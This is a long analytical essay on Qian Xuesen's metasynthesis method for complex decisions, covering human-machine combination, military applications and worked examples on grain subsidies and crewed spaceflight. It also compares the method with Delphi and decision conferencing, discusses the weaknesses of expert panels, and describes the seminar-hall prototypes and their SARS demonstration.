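Qian's premises do not justify the word "only". The economist Friedrich Hayek started from similar premises in 1945, arguing that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. He concluded that no central body should try to collect it, because people would use it better through prices and local decisions. An army can apply the same idea by giving junior commanders an aim and letting them choose how to reach it. Qian, who had spent his career in state programmes, assumed that someone at the centre would decide.

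Experts also won't necessarily succeed where models fail. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from political experts between the 1980s and 2003, and on average they did worse than simple statistical rules. A defender of Qian could reasonably reply that Tetlock's experts worked alone, without models to check them, while metasynthesis combines the two. But whether the combination does better has to be tested, because it doesn't follow from the 1990 premises.

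### The thinking that machines lacked

Qian had a theory of why people could contribute something computers could not. He called the subject *siwei kexue*, the science of thinking, which his followers usually translate as "noetic science". It was one of eleven branches in his classification of all knowledge. *Qian Xuesen's Contemporary System of Science and Technology and Meta-synthesis* (2001) sets out this classification as a grid, dividing each branch into basic theory, technical science and applied technology.

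In Dai's account, noetic science covers three kinds of deliberate thought. Logical thinking moves in explicit steps, and logicians have studied it well. Image-based or intuitive thinking grasps a pattern all at once, as when an experienced officer sees from a map that one hill matters more than the rest. Creative thinking uses both and is the source of wisdom. Dai holds that a new idea usually begins with an image-based leap between distant things and ends with an experiment or calculation to check it.

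Qian believed that people could think in images, whereas the computers of the 1980s worked by logic. Two expensive projects seemed to support his view. Japan's Fifth Generation programme, launched in 1982, tried to build machines that would reason by very fast logical inference, and China started its own intelligent-computer project under a national high-technology plan known as 863. Dai (2004), in *Man-Computer Cooperative Intelligent Science and Intelligent Technology*, writes that the two projects greatly changed how people understood the automation of intelligence, and that Qian responded by stressing systems that combine people and machines. The projects are good evidence against one way of building intelligent machines, but weaker evidence about machines in general.

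Qian does not seem to have thought the limits of computers were permanent. In the 1990s Dai's student Yin Hongfeng modelled image-based thinking with artificial neural networks, programs that learn associations from examples. According to Dai, Qian corrected the paper word by word and thought the subject deserved an epoch-making treatment. In March 1992 Qian wrote to Dai about the proposed seminar hall, a networked room for experts and computers. He grouped experts and AI systems together as sources of non-logical intelligence drawn from experience. Logic was to come from how the hall organised them.

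Psychologists were having a similar argument about creativity. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, saw it as a form of problem-solving that a computer could reproduce. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi replied that programs left out interest, persistence, dissatisfaction and social setting. Dai sides with Csikszentmihalyi, partly because he treats creativity as social. Qian likewise thought that many brains linked by an information network could think at a higher level than any one of them, which is a reason to consult a panel instead of a single wise commander.

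This led to the principle of human-machine combination (*renji jiehe*), in which people lead by deciding the key points and machines do the repetitive work. In planning a river crossing, for example, the commander would choose whether to cross, where, and what losses to accept. The computer would work out a timetable for several thousand vehicles and redo it each time a bridge was lost. Dai says that earlier generations made decisions with their clever brains, and that the combination lets their successors make better ones.

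Qian's own argument for keeping people in charge rests mainly on what machines cannot do, so it weakens as machines improve. Another argument does not depend on their abilities. *Meta-synthesis approach to complex system modeling* treats the problems of open complex giant systems as "ill-structured or wicked". Planning theorists introduced the word "wicked" in the 1970s for problems whose definition is in dispute because people disagree about what would count as a solution. Whether taking a city by Friday is worth 2,000 casualties is a problem of this kind. Even a perfect casualty forecast would not settle it, because the answer depends on what losses the army and its political leaders are willing to accept.

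### Yu's stronger claim

Yu went further than the 1990 paper and held that a problem machines can solve alone is not truly complex. This could be a finding about complex problems or part of his definition of them, depending on what he meant by "complex".

Yu and Gong (1999), in *A New Developing Science Field*, describe complex giant systems as a class of problem that reductionist methods cannot handle and that needs a new methodology. Miao reports that Qian made the same distinction, calling a system simple if reductionism works on it and complex if it does not. This definition makes Yu's claim circular. A program breaks a task into explicit steps, so whenever a computer succeeded alone, Yu could say that the method was reductionist and the problem had been simple. No machine could prove the claim wrong, but it would also give no information about machines.

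The ladder makes the claim testable, because an analyst can count a system's parts and kinds of part, and check whether the parts learn, before anyone attempts the problem. Weather is a difficult case for the claim. The atmosphere has vast numbers of parts, levels running from cloud droplets to the jet stream, and constant exchange with the sun and sea, and the 1990 paper listed geographical systems among the open complex giant ones. Yet computers forecast the weather from equations, and their forecasts have improved for decades. Yu could reply that air does not learn, but the claim would then be only that machines cannot solve problems about people on their own. Recent AI bears directly on that.

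Yu's sentence also blurs the difference between systems and problems. A society is an open complex giant system, but some questions about it are easy, such as how many children now aged five will reach school-leaving age in 2040, give or take deaths and migration. A computer can answer that well on its own. Predicting what those children will want to do for a living is far harder, though the system is the same.

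The claim is more useful as working advice. A headquarters could give machines the tasks they have shown they can do and save officers' time for the rest. But this division of work would have to change as machines improve, and the advice doesn't guarantee that any particular decision will stay with humans.

### War on the ladder

Qian, Yu and Dai developed their method from work on social, human-body and geographical systems. Researchers at the PLA's National Defense University, including the wargame designer Hu Xiaofeng, extended it to war. Hu knew Qian's ideas from his training, and his move from campaign games to strategic ones probably pushed him further towards them. A campaign game can work with only units, terrain and loss rates, but a modeller who adds voters, allies and trade is modelling societies in conflict.

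*Hall for Workshop of Metasynthetic Engineering* (Wang Danli, Zheng Nan and Liu Chenglin, 2021) lists Hu's group among the main Chinese researchers on metasynthesis. The group studied strategic decision-making and proposed XOD, a computer environment where experts could discuss military strategy. Dai writes that Qian had himself drawn on battle simulation and on military command and communications work when he designed the seminar hall, and had compared its layout to a command post's display room.

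War easily meets the ladder's conditions. Armies contain many kinds of unit at many levels, the people in them learn, alliances and supply lines shift, and weather and public opinion affect the fighting from outside. The conclusion that experts should work through the problem in rounds with computers fits war less well, for reasons that have little to do with how many parts a war has.

War differs from economic planning in that it has an enemy. People evade an economic policy when it suits them, but they rarely organise to make the planners' forecast wrong. An enemy does, using decoys, false radio traffic and feigned retreats. If a panel of generals agrees that the attack will come in the north, the other side has every reason to encourage that belief and attack in the south. Game theory at least includes the opponent's choices in the calculation, so the paper's dismissal of it does more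 harm in war than in economic planning. A panel could partly compensate by assigning members to play the enemy, as wargamers do.

Secrecy also limits the expertise available. Economists can survey households and publish the results for others to check, but a war-planning panel relies on intelligence reports about the enemy that few people may read, and it often cannot invite the person who knows most. Qian had faced the same problem with the DF-2A's warhead.

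Metasynthesis is also too slow for some decisions. Experts need days or weeks to discuss a model, send it back and look at new results, but a ship's crew facing an incoming missile may have less than a minute. Navies have for decades fitted guns that can find and fire at such missiles automatically. This fits Qian's classification, under which one missile flying at one ship is a simple system that he would have expected a machine to handle.

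A war therefore involves problems at several levels. Intercepting a missile belongs near the bottom, deciding whether to start the war belongs at the top, and a great deal of ordinary staff work falls in between. Qian's argument is most convincing for slow, large decisions, such as which forces to build or how to plan a campaign in peacetime. It offers much less help to a brigade commander with twenty minutes to decide, who also has to deal with many people who learn but has no time to convene a panel.

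### Santa Fe and the missing theory

American researchers working on similar problems started with the parts of a system rather than the whole. The Santa Fe Institute, founded in New Mexico in 1984, brought together physicists, economists and biologists to look for laws common to all complex systems. John Holland, one of its leading figures, studied what he called complex adaptive systems, in which many independent agents follow a few local rules, adapt to one another and together produce large-scale patterns that nobody designed. A researcher can write the rules into a program, run it and watch for the patterns. Miao considers this close to an experimental method for studying how wholes arise from parts.

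Andrew Ilachinski, at the US Center for Naval Analyses, applied this to combat in the 1990s as an alternative to Lanchester's equations. Each simulated soldier had weights for how strongly to move towards comrades, enemies or the objective. Groups sometimes outflanked or surrounded the other side, although he had written no rule for flanking. A Lanchester model could not produce this behaviour, because it contains only numbers of weapons. The analyst still chooses the rules and weights, so the soldiers adapt only within those limits.

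Qian and the Santa Fe school agreed that analysts cannot understand such systems by adding up their parts. But Santa Fe researchers observed their models from outside, while Qian made experts part of the method and left the final judgment to them. *System Science and Complexity (I)*, a Chinese survey comparing the two schools, treats Qian's combination of people and computers as the distinguishing feature of research on open complex giant systems.

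Miao thinks the Americans looked for mechanisms and built models that others could run, but did not let people lead. The Chinese, in Miao's view, took a broader view and tackled particular societies, but neglected the basic question of what both schools call emergence, how a whole comes to have properties that its parts lack. Miao concludes that neither school had produced a general theory. Miao also quotes the phrase "from complexity to perplexity" as an admission from Santa Fe, although it comes from the title of a sceptical article that the journalist John Horgan wrote for *Scientific American* in 1995.

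On the Chinese side, Miao is blunter. He says that a first attempt at a book on the basic theory, which Qian called systematology, came to nothing, and that Qian's ideas about complex giant systems were still "very rough". He adds that researchers knew nothing of the mechanism that gives such systems their properties and had made no serious effort to find it. Miao accepts that metasynthesis is a workable method for forecasts and decisions, but argues that it pools what experts already believe and cannot reveal why the system behaves as it does. Miao writes as a sympathetic insider, and in *Qian Xuesen and System Science* (2001) he calls Qian the tutor of the whole field in China.

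The gap did not close quickly. In 2016 Guo Lei, a mathematician at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was still explaining what the subject covered and what it was for in an article called *What Is Systematology*. In 2021 Wang Danli and colleagues, who favour metasynthesis, reported Miao's criticism without answering it.

A method can be useful without a theory. Engineers built working steam engines long before physicists explained them, but they could see at once whether a pump raised more water. A panel advising on a war cannot check its advice that quickly. Without a theory, it also cannot estimate how wrong its answer might be or tell whether experienced people tend to judge that kind of problem well.

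## How does metasynthesis work, step by step?

Qian's followers have a procedure for metasynthesis but no theory of why it should give good answers. The method's full name is "metasynthesis from the qualitative to the quantitative", and the order matters. Ma Ainai, a remote-sensing specialist at Peking University, explains in an essay on Qian's scientific thought that Qian at first spoke of "combining" qualitative and quantitative methods. He gave that up because researchers would force a qualitative problem into an existing formula, for example by treating the atmosphere as a simple balance of heat. Qian wanted people to work out in words what they thought was going on, and only then to build a model that suited it.

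### Experts, knowledge and machines

Yu Jingyuan, Qian's co-author on the 1990 paper, later described three working parts in more detail: experts, machines and knowledge (Yu and Zhou, 2005, *Knowledge System Construction and Knowledge Creation in HWMSE*). The experts bring judgement, experience, private information and the ability to stimulate each other's thinking. The machines calculate, search, store and display. Knowledge covers data, theories, models, records of past cases and whatever the group has learned about reaching decisions. Some of it is in the experts' heads and some is on the computers.

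The experts give the modellers hypotheses and estimates, and the modellers return forecasts and charts. Both groups add to the stock of knowledge as they work, so later panels should start with more than earlier ones did.

Yu and Zhou separate general knowledge, such as how to run a discussion or merge opinions, from knowledge of the particular subject under study. They think a panel needs a lot of subject knowledge because of what they saw at Chinese workshops on the state of the economy. Economists there picked up bits of information from one another and presented forecasts that sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted. They had little common ground for developing the argument further, and their policy suggestions were scattered. Yu and Zhou blame missing information, partial views of the economy and too much reliance on particular theories.

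A shared model should help with the missing information and the partial views, because two economists who disagree can look for the equation or number where they differ. It seems less likely to fix over-reliance on a theory, since somebody has to choose the theory behind the model.

### A cycle worked through: farm prices and wages

The case Qian's circle cites most comes from the 710 Institute, a space-industry research institute where Yu worked. Wang and colleagues say its projects on price subsidies, pricing and wages combined people's experience with data to move from qualitative to quantitative understanding.

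In 1979 the government raised the price it paid farmers for grain by about a fifth and offered a 50 per cent premium on whatever they delivered above their quota. It left the price in city shops unchanged, so the treasury paid the difference, and the bill grew as harvests improved. Economists wanted to raise shop prices, cut the subsidy and raise wages to protect city families. The institute had to work out how this would affect the budget, the markets and living standards.

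A cycle begins with a panel, in this case of economists, administrators and systems engineers. They pool what they know, agree on what the problem is and propose hypotheses, which at this stage are only informed opinions. One might be that the state can raise prices and wages together and reduce the subsidy without making city families poorer.

The panel then decides what the model has to contain, by sorting the quantities involved into four kinds.

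| Kind of variable | What it describes | Examples for farm prices |
|---|---|---|
| State | The condition of the system at a given moment | Grain stocks, household savings |
| Environment | Influences the government cannot set | Weather, world grain prices |
| Control | What the government can set | Shop prices, state wages |
| Output | What the panel will judge a policy by | Budget deficit, living standards |

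If the panel leaves household savings off the list, no later calculation can reveal that a policy would cause a run on the banks.

Next the modellers write equations and run them. Here is a toy example with invented numbers, far smaller than any real study. Farmers must deliver 30 billion kilograms of grain at 0.36 yuan per kilogram, and the state pays 0.54 for each kilogram above that. It sells everything it buys at 0.30. If farmers deliver 50 billion kilograms, the state pays 21.6 billion yuan and takes in 15 billion, a loss, or subsidy, of 6.6 billion. If they deliver 60 billion, the loss is 9 billion. A fifth more grain raises the subsidy by more than a third, because the state buys all the extra grain at the higher price.

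To test the policy, the modellers raise the shop price to 0.40 and add 6 billion yuan to wages, which exactly covers what city families pay extra on 60 billion kilograms. The loss on grain falls to 3 billion yuan, but the added wages keep the total at 9 billion, so the treasury saves nothing at first. If deliveries and sales rise to 66 billion kilograms the next year, the new policy costs 9.84 billion yuan, compared with 10.44 billion under the old one.

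The results go back to the panel, which looks for problems. A trade official might object that families will stock up as soon as they hear about the price rise. If they buy two months' extra grain at the old price, the state forgoes 10 billion kilograms × 0.10 yuan, or 1 billion yuan, which is more than the 0.6 billion that the new policy saves in the second year. A finance official might ask who pays the higher wages. State factories would, and they would then hand less profit to the treasury, so the model needs an equation for profits. The modellers add the stockpiling figure and the new equation, then run the model again.

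They also run variants of the policy. Testing three sizes of price rise, three levels of wage compensation, and whether to announce the rise in advance takes 18 runs (3 × 3 × 2). The rounds end when the panel finds the results credible and agrees on a recommendation. In Qian's view, the original opinion then has a quantitative basis.

*Metasynthesis of complicated decision making problem solving* offers a three-layer variant in which people simplify the problem qualitatively, analyse it quantitatively, and then combine the two to solve it. Its designers considered this closer to how people normally think. The variant differs from Qian's cycle mainly in how it divides the work.

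Qian wanted experts to contribute objections like the trade official's. China's past data contained little evidence of how shoppers would react to a large price reform, because the state had kept prices nearly fixed for decades. In August 1988, news that the leadership planned to free most prices set off panic buying and heavy withdrawals from savings banks, and the leadership backed down within weeks.

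In 1985 the government raised city prices for pork and other foods and paid residents a monthly allowance to compensate. This resembles the package in the 710 Institute's question, but many economists were urging something similar, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the study influenced the decision. The case is also weak evidence for metasynthesis because it isn't an independent test. Qian, Yu and Dai partly derived the method from the institute's work before publishing it in 1990.

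### Should China send people into space?

A second case involved a choice that was harder to measure in money. In *The Practice of Meta-synthesis*, Qian Zhenye, Yang Guangyao and colleagues (2006) describe a study of whether China, as a developing country, should have a crewed space programme and, if so, what strategy and technology it should use. They say they followed Qian Xuesen's method because the question was at once political, economic, military, social and technical.

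They answered that China could not do without crewed spaceflight but could not pursue it on a grand scale either. It should begin with a space capsule and develop steadily. They argued that rushing to catch up with the leading countries would end in trouble, and that hesitating too much would waste the opportunity.

Chinese specialists had spent the late 1980s arguing over whether to build a capsule or a reusable spaceplane, which was more advanced but much harder to build. The government approved a capsule programme in September 1992, and the first Chinese astronaut flew in October 2003. The recommendation therefore matched China's choice on the main point, and that choice worked. But the account appeared three years after the flight, in a journal issue celebrating Qian Xuesen's 95th birthday. People who backed the winning option are more likely to write up their method than those who backed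 the spaceplane, who may have used much the same method.

Computers could estimate the cost of each vehicle, the weight a rocket must lift and the years of work, but not how many forgone irrigation projects national prestige was worth. A panel facing a choice like this needs a way to weigh unlike things against each other.

### Turning judgements into numbers

Yu and Zhou include the analytic hierarchy process among the tools for reaching consensus. The American mathematician Thomas Saaty developed it in the 1970s. Experts often find it hard to give a factor an exact weight in a decision, such as 65 per cent for safety, but easier to compare two factors at a time. Saaty therefore asked them only to compare pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (overwhelmingly more important).

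Suppose a panel is choosing between a capsule and a spaceplane on three criteria: the chance of success with existing industry (A), cost (B) and the technology's future value (C). One expert rates A as 3 times as important as B and 5 times as important as C, and B as twice as important as C. The analyst puts these ratings in a grid and fills in the reverse comparisons as fractions.

| | A | B | C | Weight |
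|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.65 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.23 |
| C | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.12 |

To get the weights, the analyst multiplies the numbers in each row and takes the cube root, since there are three items. This gives ∛15 = 2.47 for A, ∛(2/3) = 0.87 for B and ∛(1/10) = 0.46 for C. Dividing each by their total, 3.80, makes the weights add up to 1. (Saaty's own procedure uses the grid's principal eigenvector, which comes to the same thing for three items.)

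The expert's answers are not perfectly consistent, because if A is 3 times B and B is twice C, A should be 6 times C, not 5. Saaty's consistency ratio measures how serious this is. The analyst multiplies row A by the weights and adds the results, which gives 0.648 + 3 × 0.2297 + 5 × 0.122, or about 1.947. Dividing that by A's own weight gives 3.004. Perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3, the number of items. The excess, divided by 2 (one less than the number of items), is about 0.002. Saaty divided this by 0.58, the average for grids of three items filled in at random. The ratio is about 0.003, far below his limit of 0.1. If the expert had instead said that C was twice as important as A and kept the other answers, A would rank above B, B above C, and C above A. The ratio would then be 0.63, and the analyst would ask the expert to reconsider.

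The expert rates the options in the same way. Suppose the expert judges the capsule 4 times better than the spaceplane on the chance of success and 3 times better on cost, but the spaceplane 5 times better on later value. The capsule's shares are then 0.8, 0.75 and 0.17. Their weighted sum is 0.71, against 0.29 for the spaceplane.

The consistency ratio measures whether an expert's judgments are consistent with each other, so an expert whose judgments are wrong can still score well. The result also depends on which options the panel lists. In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example in which option B beats option A by 0.47 to 0.45. When they added an exact copy of B to the list, A won by 0.37 to 0.29. Saaty's defenders reply that panels should remove near-duplicates first, or score each option against a fixed standard. Both remedies depend on someone noticing the problem. If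 a panel listed two similar capsules beside one spaceplane, the spaceplane could win even though one capsule alone would have beaten it.

### Merging two experts

To merge two experts' grids, the analyst usually takes the geometric mean of each pair of answers, which is the square root of their product. Suppose a second expert rates A and B as equal, A as 3 times C, and B as twice C. The merged answers are √(3 × 1) = 1.73 for A against B, √(5 × 3) = 3.87 for A against C, and 2 for B against C. The merged weights are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, which fall between the first expert's weights and the second's (0.44, 0.39 and 0.17).

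The geometric mean avoids a contradiction that the ordinary average can produce. If one expert thinks A is 3 times as important as B and another thinks the reverse, the ordinary average of 3 and 1/3 is 1.67 both for A against B and for B against A, so each would be more important than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, which makes them equally important.

If the second expert holds exactly the opposite view on every pair, most of the weight falls on later value and the spaceplane wins by 0.58 to 0.42. When the two experts' grids are merged, every entry is 1, each criterion gets a third of the weight, and the capsule wins by 0.57 to 0.43. The merged grid's consistency ratio is zero, which means its entries are perfectly consistent. The panel therefore appears to have reached a coherent view, but neither expert holds it, and the merged result no longer shows their disagreement,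 which is what a decision-maker most needs to know about.

Chinese researchers know this is a problem. *Meta-synthesis approach to complex system modeling* reports that the leaders of a national project on the method asked one of its research groups how to integrate experts' opinions when these conflict sharply in debate, and how to combine existing models into a new one for an unfamiliar problem. According to the paper, both questions still perplexed metasynthesis researchers.

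### Delphi and Western decision support

Western researchers had been working on expert panels since the early 1950s, when Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer at RAND developed the Delphi method. They asked seven experts to estimate, from the viewpoint of a Soviet planner, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The experts never met. They answered questionnaires over five rounds, and between rounds they received anonymous information about each other's reasoning. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, but by the end the highest was only about twice the lowest.

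Like metasynthesis, Delphi uses repeated rounds to seek agreement among experts. The main difference is that between rounds, Delphi gives the experts a summary of other people's opinions, while metasynthesis gives them the output of a model, which can surprise them all. Delphi compensates with anonymity, which lets a junior member contradict a famous one without either of them knowing it, whereas Qian's experts are supposed to argue together.

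Researchers have also tested Delphi much more thoroughly. In a 1999 review of the experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of separate opinions in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. Other reviewers were less impressed and thought that much of the convergence came from pressure to conform, which anonymity reduces but does not remove. For example, an expert may move an estimate towards 200 bombs only because everyone else said 200.

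In the 1980s American researchers, notably at the University of Arizona, built rooms where people at networked computers could type ideas anonymously and at the same time, then vote. These systems helped larger groups produce more ideas and made it harder for one person to dominate, but they did little modelling.

Decision conferencing, which began in the United States around 1980 and which Lawrence Phillips developed further in London, comes closer to Qian's idea. Over two or three days, a facilitator leads the people responsible for a decision while an analyst in the room builds a computer model of their judgements. The group reviews the results, raises objections and changes the model. Phillips held that a model was good enough when it prompted no new insights in the group. Like metasynthesis, his method uses a panel, a computer and repeated rounds, and it stops when the participants are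 satisfied. But the models are much smaller than an economic simulation, and the participants are usually responsible for the decision themselves, whereas the 710 Institute was advising a government.

Metasynthesis is therefore less distinctive than some of its supporters suggest. *Meta-synthesis approach to complex system modeling* argues that Qian's seminar hall can do everything decision support systems do, with more emphasis on creating knowledge. Yu and Zhou contrast their design with systems that treat the person as a mere "user", and with meetings where everyone has a computer but works on it separately. These contrasts are fair to many Western products of the time but not to decision conferencing. Qian's contribution is more his ambition to run such a cycle with large simulations, many disciplines and a growing store of past cases, on problems as large as a national economy.

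According to the 2005 survey, researchers who reviewed Western decision support in 2002 blamed its failure to meet its early goals more on people than on technology. They pointed to limited understanding, prejudice and too much belief in experts. These problems are a particular concern for metasynthesis because it puts experts in charge.

### Where the cycle can go wrong

Whoever commissions a study usually picks the panel, and so has some influence over the answer. Even an honestly chosen panel can be unreliable if the experts are too alike. If the errors of ten economists have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they trained in the same school, their average is only about as reliable as that of 1.8 independent economists (10/(1 + 9 × 0.5)). With a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 5.3. This is a good argument for Qian's insistence on many disciplines.

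Yu and Zhou propose keeping a file on each expert's past contributions so that experts can compare and learn from them. An organiser could use the files to choose a panel, but it would take years to collect enough outcomes to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

*Soft OR in China* (Li and Zhu, 2013), a critical history of operations research methods there, raises an objection that better forecasters would not resolve. It borrows from the economist Wu Jinglian a distinction between two sources of complexity, scattered information and conflicting interests. It argues that Qian was strong on information but contributed almost nothing on interests, and that he never discussed power or social conflict in his work on open complex giant systems. The grain example contains such a conflict, because city families pay an extra 0.6 billion yuan for the added 6 billion kilograms, exactly what the treasury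 saves in the second year. A forecast can estimate that transfer, but it cannot settle whether city families ought to pay it.

Li and Zhu accept that Qian's approach worked reasonably well early in the reform period, when most groups were gaining. They say leaders later turned to policy scientists and public administration experts for strategic decisions. An organiser could add representatives of farmers and factory workers to the panel, but the rounds would then become partly a negotiation. Agreement would mean the parties had made a deal, which may be a good outcome but is not evidence that the model is right.

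Rank can also keep panel members from saying what they think. Li and Zhu point out that Western methods for structuring messy problems assume people can speak freely, an assumption that was at best unreliable in China. They warn that such methods, when reduced to technical toolkits, may "legitimate the agendas of the rich and the powerful". The danger is the same for a ministry panel and greater for an army panel, where the senior member may write the others' promotion reports.

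Some practical methods can reduce deference. Yu and Zhou's list of consensus tools also includes the nominal group technique, in which members write down their ideas in silence before anyone speaks. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy stayed away from some meetings of his advisers so that they would argue more freely. Neither method helps much if everyone already knows which answer the leader wants. That seems to have been less of a problem with the crewed-space question, since the specialists argued in earnest for years. But even there Qian's standing mattered. Chinese accounts report that in 1989, when the spaceplane had strong support, he asked for the capsule proposal to go to the leadership as well. He was probably right, but the same opinion from a less eminent engineer might have had no effect.

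Models bent to fit opinion are harder to detect, because the method asks experts to correct the model. Agreement between the panel and the model is informative only if the panel did not adjust the model to produce it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the panel's initial judgement is right 60 per cent of the time, an unadjusted model is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If the panel keeps adjusting the model until it gives the expected answer, the final result is still right 60 per cent of the time, so the study has only made the panel more confident. If the panel writes down its answer first and leaves the model alone, the two will agree about 54 per cent of the time, and when they agree they will be right about 78 per cent of the time.

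Flexible models make the forcing easy. Ma gives a general formula for geographical problems, *y* = *a*₀ × *x*₁^*a*₁ × *x*₂^*a*₂ and so on, in which the researcher chooses the ratios *x* that seem to matter and fits the exponents to data. The exponents may vary with place and time, which suits real landscapes. But a formula whose constants can all change from one place to the next will match almost any record, even a mistaken one.

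A defender of the method can say that experts should correct a model when it is wrong, as the trade official did about hoarding. The remedy is to separate corrections backed by a reason from those made only because someone dislikes the result. Panels could record their expectations before each run, log every change with its justification, and hold some data back from fitting. The hoarding objection would count as a justified correction because anyone can check it against shoppers' past behavior.

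Seeking agreement can hide differences of opinion, as the merged grids illustrate. A panel can limit this by reporting the spread of views alongside the average and quoting the strongest dissent. Strategic assumption surfacing and testing, one of the Western methods that the 2005 survey compares with metasynthesis, goes further by splitting people into groups around rival assumptions and having them challenge each other's assumptions before anyone looks for common ground.

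Supporters have said much less about what would count as metasynthesis failing. If the panel disagrees, it can hold another round, and if it agrees but events prove it wrong, it can say that conditions changed. Qian himself gave a basis for that explanation in a passage that Ma quotes, where he accepted that open complex giant systems allow only fairly short-range forecasts and that researchers must, after a while, adjust their methods in light of new observations. He thought this limitation realistic, and it probably is, but a panel can use it to excuse any particular error unless it fixed in advance how long its forecast should hold.

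Short-range forecasts can at least be checked soon. Yu and Zhou want each case file to include the practical results of a policy and a verification of the conclusions, which is most of what a test requires, but a test also needs a comparison. An organiser could give the same data and question to a panel using the full cycle, to the modellers working alone, and to a few experts whose separate guesses are averaged, and then score all three against what happened. Giving the question to two separate panels would also help show whether the answer depends on who takes part. For example, one panel might recommend announcing a price rise in advance while the other recommends secrecy.

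## Was the seminar hall built, and did it work?

Chinese researchers built several seminar halls, and the software ran. They reported the conclusions of one project to President Jiang Zemin and demonstrated another hall to his successor, Hu Jintao. But nobody appears to have published a comparison that would show whether people made better decisions in a hall than outside one.

### What Qian asked for in 1992

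Qian first modelled the hall on the display room of a military command post. In letters to colleagues in 1992, he proposed bringing together experts, databases, AI programs and computers capable of billions of operations a second, and organising them like a command post's staff and screens. Command-and-control links, which carry reports in to a headquarters and orders out, would keep the room's information up to date. Virtual reality would let the experts look around a simulated battlefield or city instead of reading tables about it. Qian liked the technology enough to coin a Chinese name for it, *lingjing*, roughly "spirit realm".

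His other model was the research seminar. Qian had attended von Kármán's at Caltech, where students could argue with professors, and he wanted the same free argument in the hall. The two models fit together awkwardly, because people in a command post work under orders and the commander can end the discussion at any time.

Networked computers also save time. If 20 experts speak for five minutes each, one round takes 100 minutes and four rounds take most of a working day. If all 20 type at once, the software can collect every opinion in about ten minutes, which leaves more time to read, argue and run models.

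Wang and colleagues list a 2002 design by Dai and a younger colleague, Cao Longbing, for a hall that ran over the internet. They also list a 2007 book by Qian and Dai with the English title *Emergence of Metasynthetic Wisdom in Cyberspace*. A military hall cannot easily run over the internet, because it needs either its own protected network or a guarded room.

### The first designs

The national 863 Program funded the first work on the hall, from 1992 to 1996, under its intelligent-computer theme. The same theme produced the Dawning computers, which reached 640 million operations a second in 1993 and a peak of about 2.5 billion in 1995, so Chinese researchers soon had roughly the speed Qian had wanted.

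The hall seems to have remained mostly a set of concepts. In 1994 Dai proposed a new discipline, "intelligent science and intelligent engineering", and ten years later he wrote that research on systems combining people and machines had made good progress since. That research progress does not show that anyone had used a hall to make a decision.

A hall for strategy or economic policy was harder to evaluate than Dai's handwriting-recognition programs, which researchers could score by counting mistakes because they knew which characters people had written.

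The PLA's National Defense University published its own design in 1999. The wargame designer Hu Xiaofeng and Si Guangya described SDE98, a discussion environment for military strategic decisions that belonged to the same line of work as XOD. Wang and colleagues write that the group approached the hall from the viewpoint of technology. That viewpoint covers how to connect experts, models and data, but not who would convene the experts or act on their advice.

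Hu's wargames did reach users, and they may have incorporated some of the hall's design. Unlike a hall, a wargame includes an opponent who acts against the plan, and it trains the players even when its forecast is wrong. Both advantages probably mattered to the PLA.

### A hall for the economy

The largest civilian attempt began in 1999 with a grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. It aimed to build a prototype hall for macroeconomic decisions and involved more than 60 researchers from 14 institutes. Li and Zhu call the project expensive at five million yuan (about 600,000 US dollars at the time), but over four years that is only about 21,000 yuan per researcher per year. They also report that computers and software always took the biggest share of the budget in metasynthesis projects, so there can't have been much left to pay economists to use the hall.

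Yu and Zhou, whose group handled the economics, stocked the hall with five collections: economic data, indicators, models, policies and past cases. They also designed discussion templates for particular tasks, such as forecasting, judging the state of the business cycle or simulating a policy. Each template set out the steps of the discussion, and people and computers both worked at every step. The moderator, whom they called the president, could look up how earlier moderators had run similar sessions.

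Other groups wrote software to help the experts argue. Tang Xijin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and colleagues developed one such program, the Group Argumentation Environment. Tang later worked with Liu Yijun and Gu Jifa on an expert consultation hall that drew the members' opinions as a two-dimensional map and calculated how far they agreed (Liu, Tang and Gu 2010, on methods and tools for expert consultation). Such a map can show a moderator that the panel has split into two camps, but it can also mislead, depending on how the software measures closeness. If it counts shared keywords, an expert who writes that tourism will recover by autumn and another who writes that it will not will appear at almost the same spot.

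Wang Danli and Dai Ruwei (2001), in *Group Consistency and Application in the Hall for Workshop*, proposed an algorithm to help the moderator bring the panel to agreement. It makes the experts' views converge step by step until it can rank the options, and they stressed the moderator's role in guiding the experts there. Many consensus procedures ask whoever is furthest from the average to reconsider. Suppose four experts score a policy 8, 7, 7 and 2 out of 10. The average is 6, so the expert who gave it 2 is asked to reconsider, though that expert may be the only one to have spotted a flaw. If that expert gives in and says 7, the panel agrees more closely but has learned nothing more about the policy.

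Yu and Zhou's group ran an experiment with Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on a real question, how much the SARS epidemic of spring 2003 would slow China's growth. A rough calculation shows how estimates could differ. Suppose travel, restaurants and similar businesses make up 10 per cent of the economy and lose 20 per cent of their output for one quarter of the year. The loss is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.5 per cent of annual output. If people make up half of that spending later in the year, the loss is only 0.25 per cent. A historian of epidemics or a hotel manager might judge better than an economist how much spending would come back.

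In September 2003 the team demonstrated the system on this question at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna founded by countries from both sides of the Cold War. According to *Meta-synthesis approach to complex system modeling*, experts in computer-based decision support from Europe, the United States, Canada and Japan took part.

SARS was a sensible choice of question because the answer would be known within months. But by the September session, the outbreak had been over since July, and the statistics bureau had already reported that growth fell from 9.9 per cent in the first quarter to 6.7 per cent in the second. The bureau's first figure for the whole year, published the following January, was 9.1 per cent, which it later raised to 10. A proper test would have compared a forecast recorded in May with those of a few economists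 working alone. The September session could show only that the software and the procedure could get through a realistic question in front of strangers.

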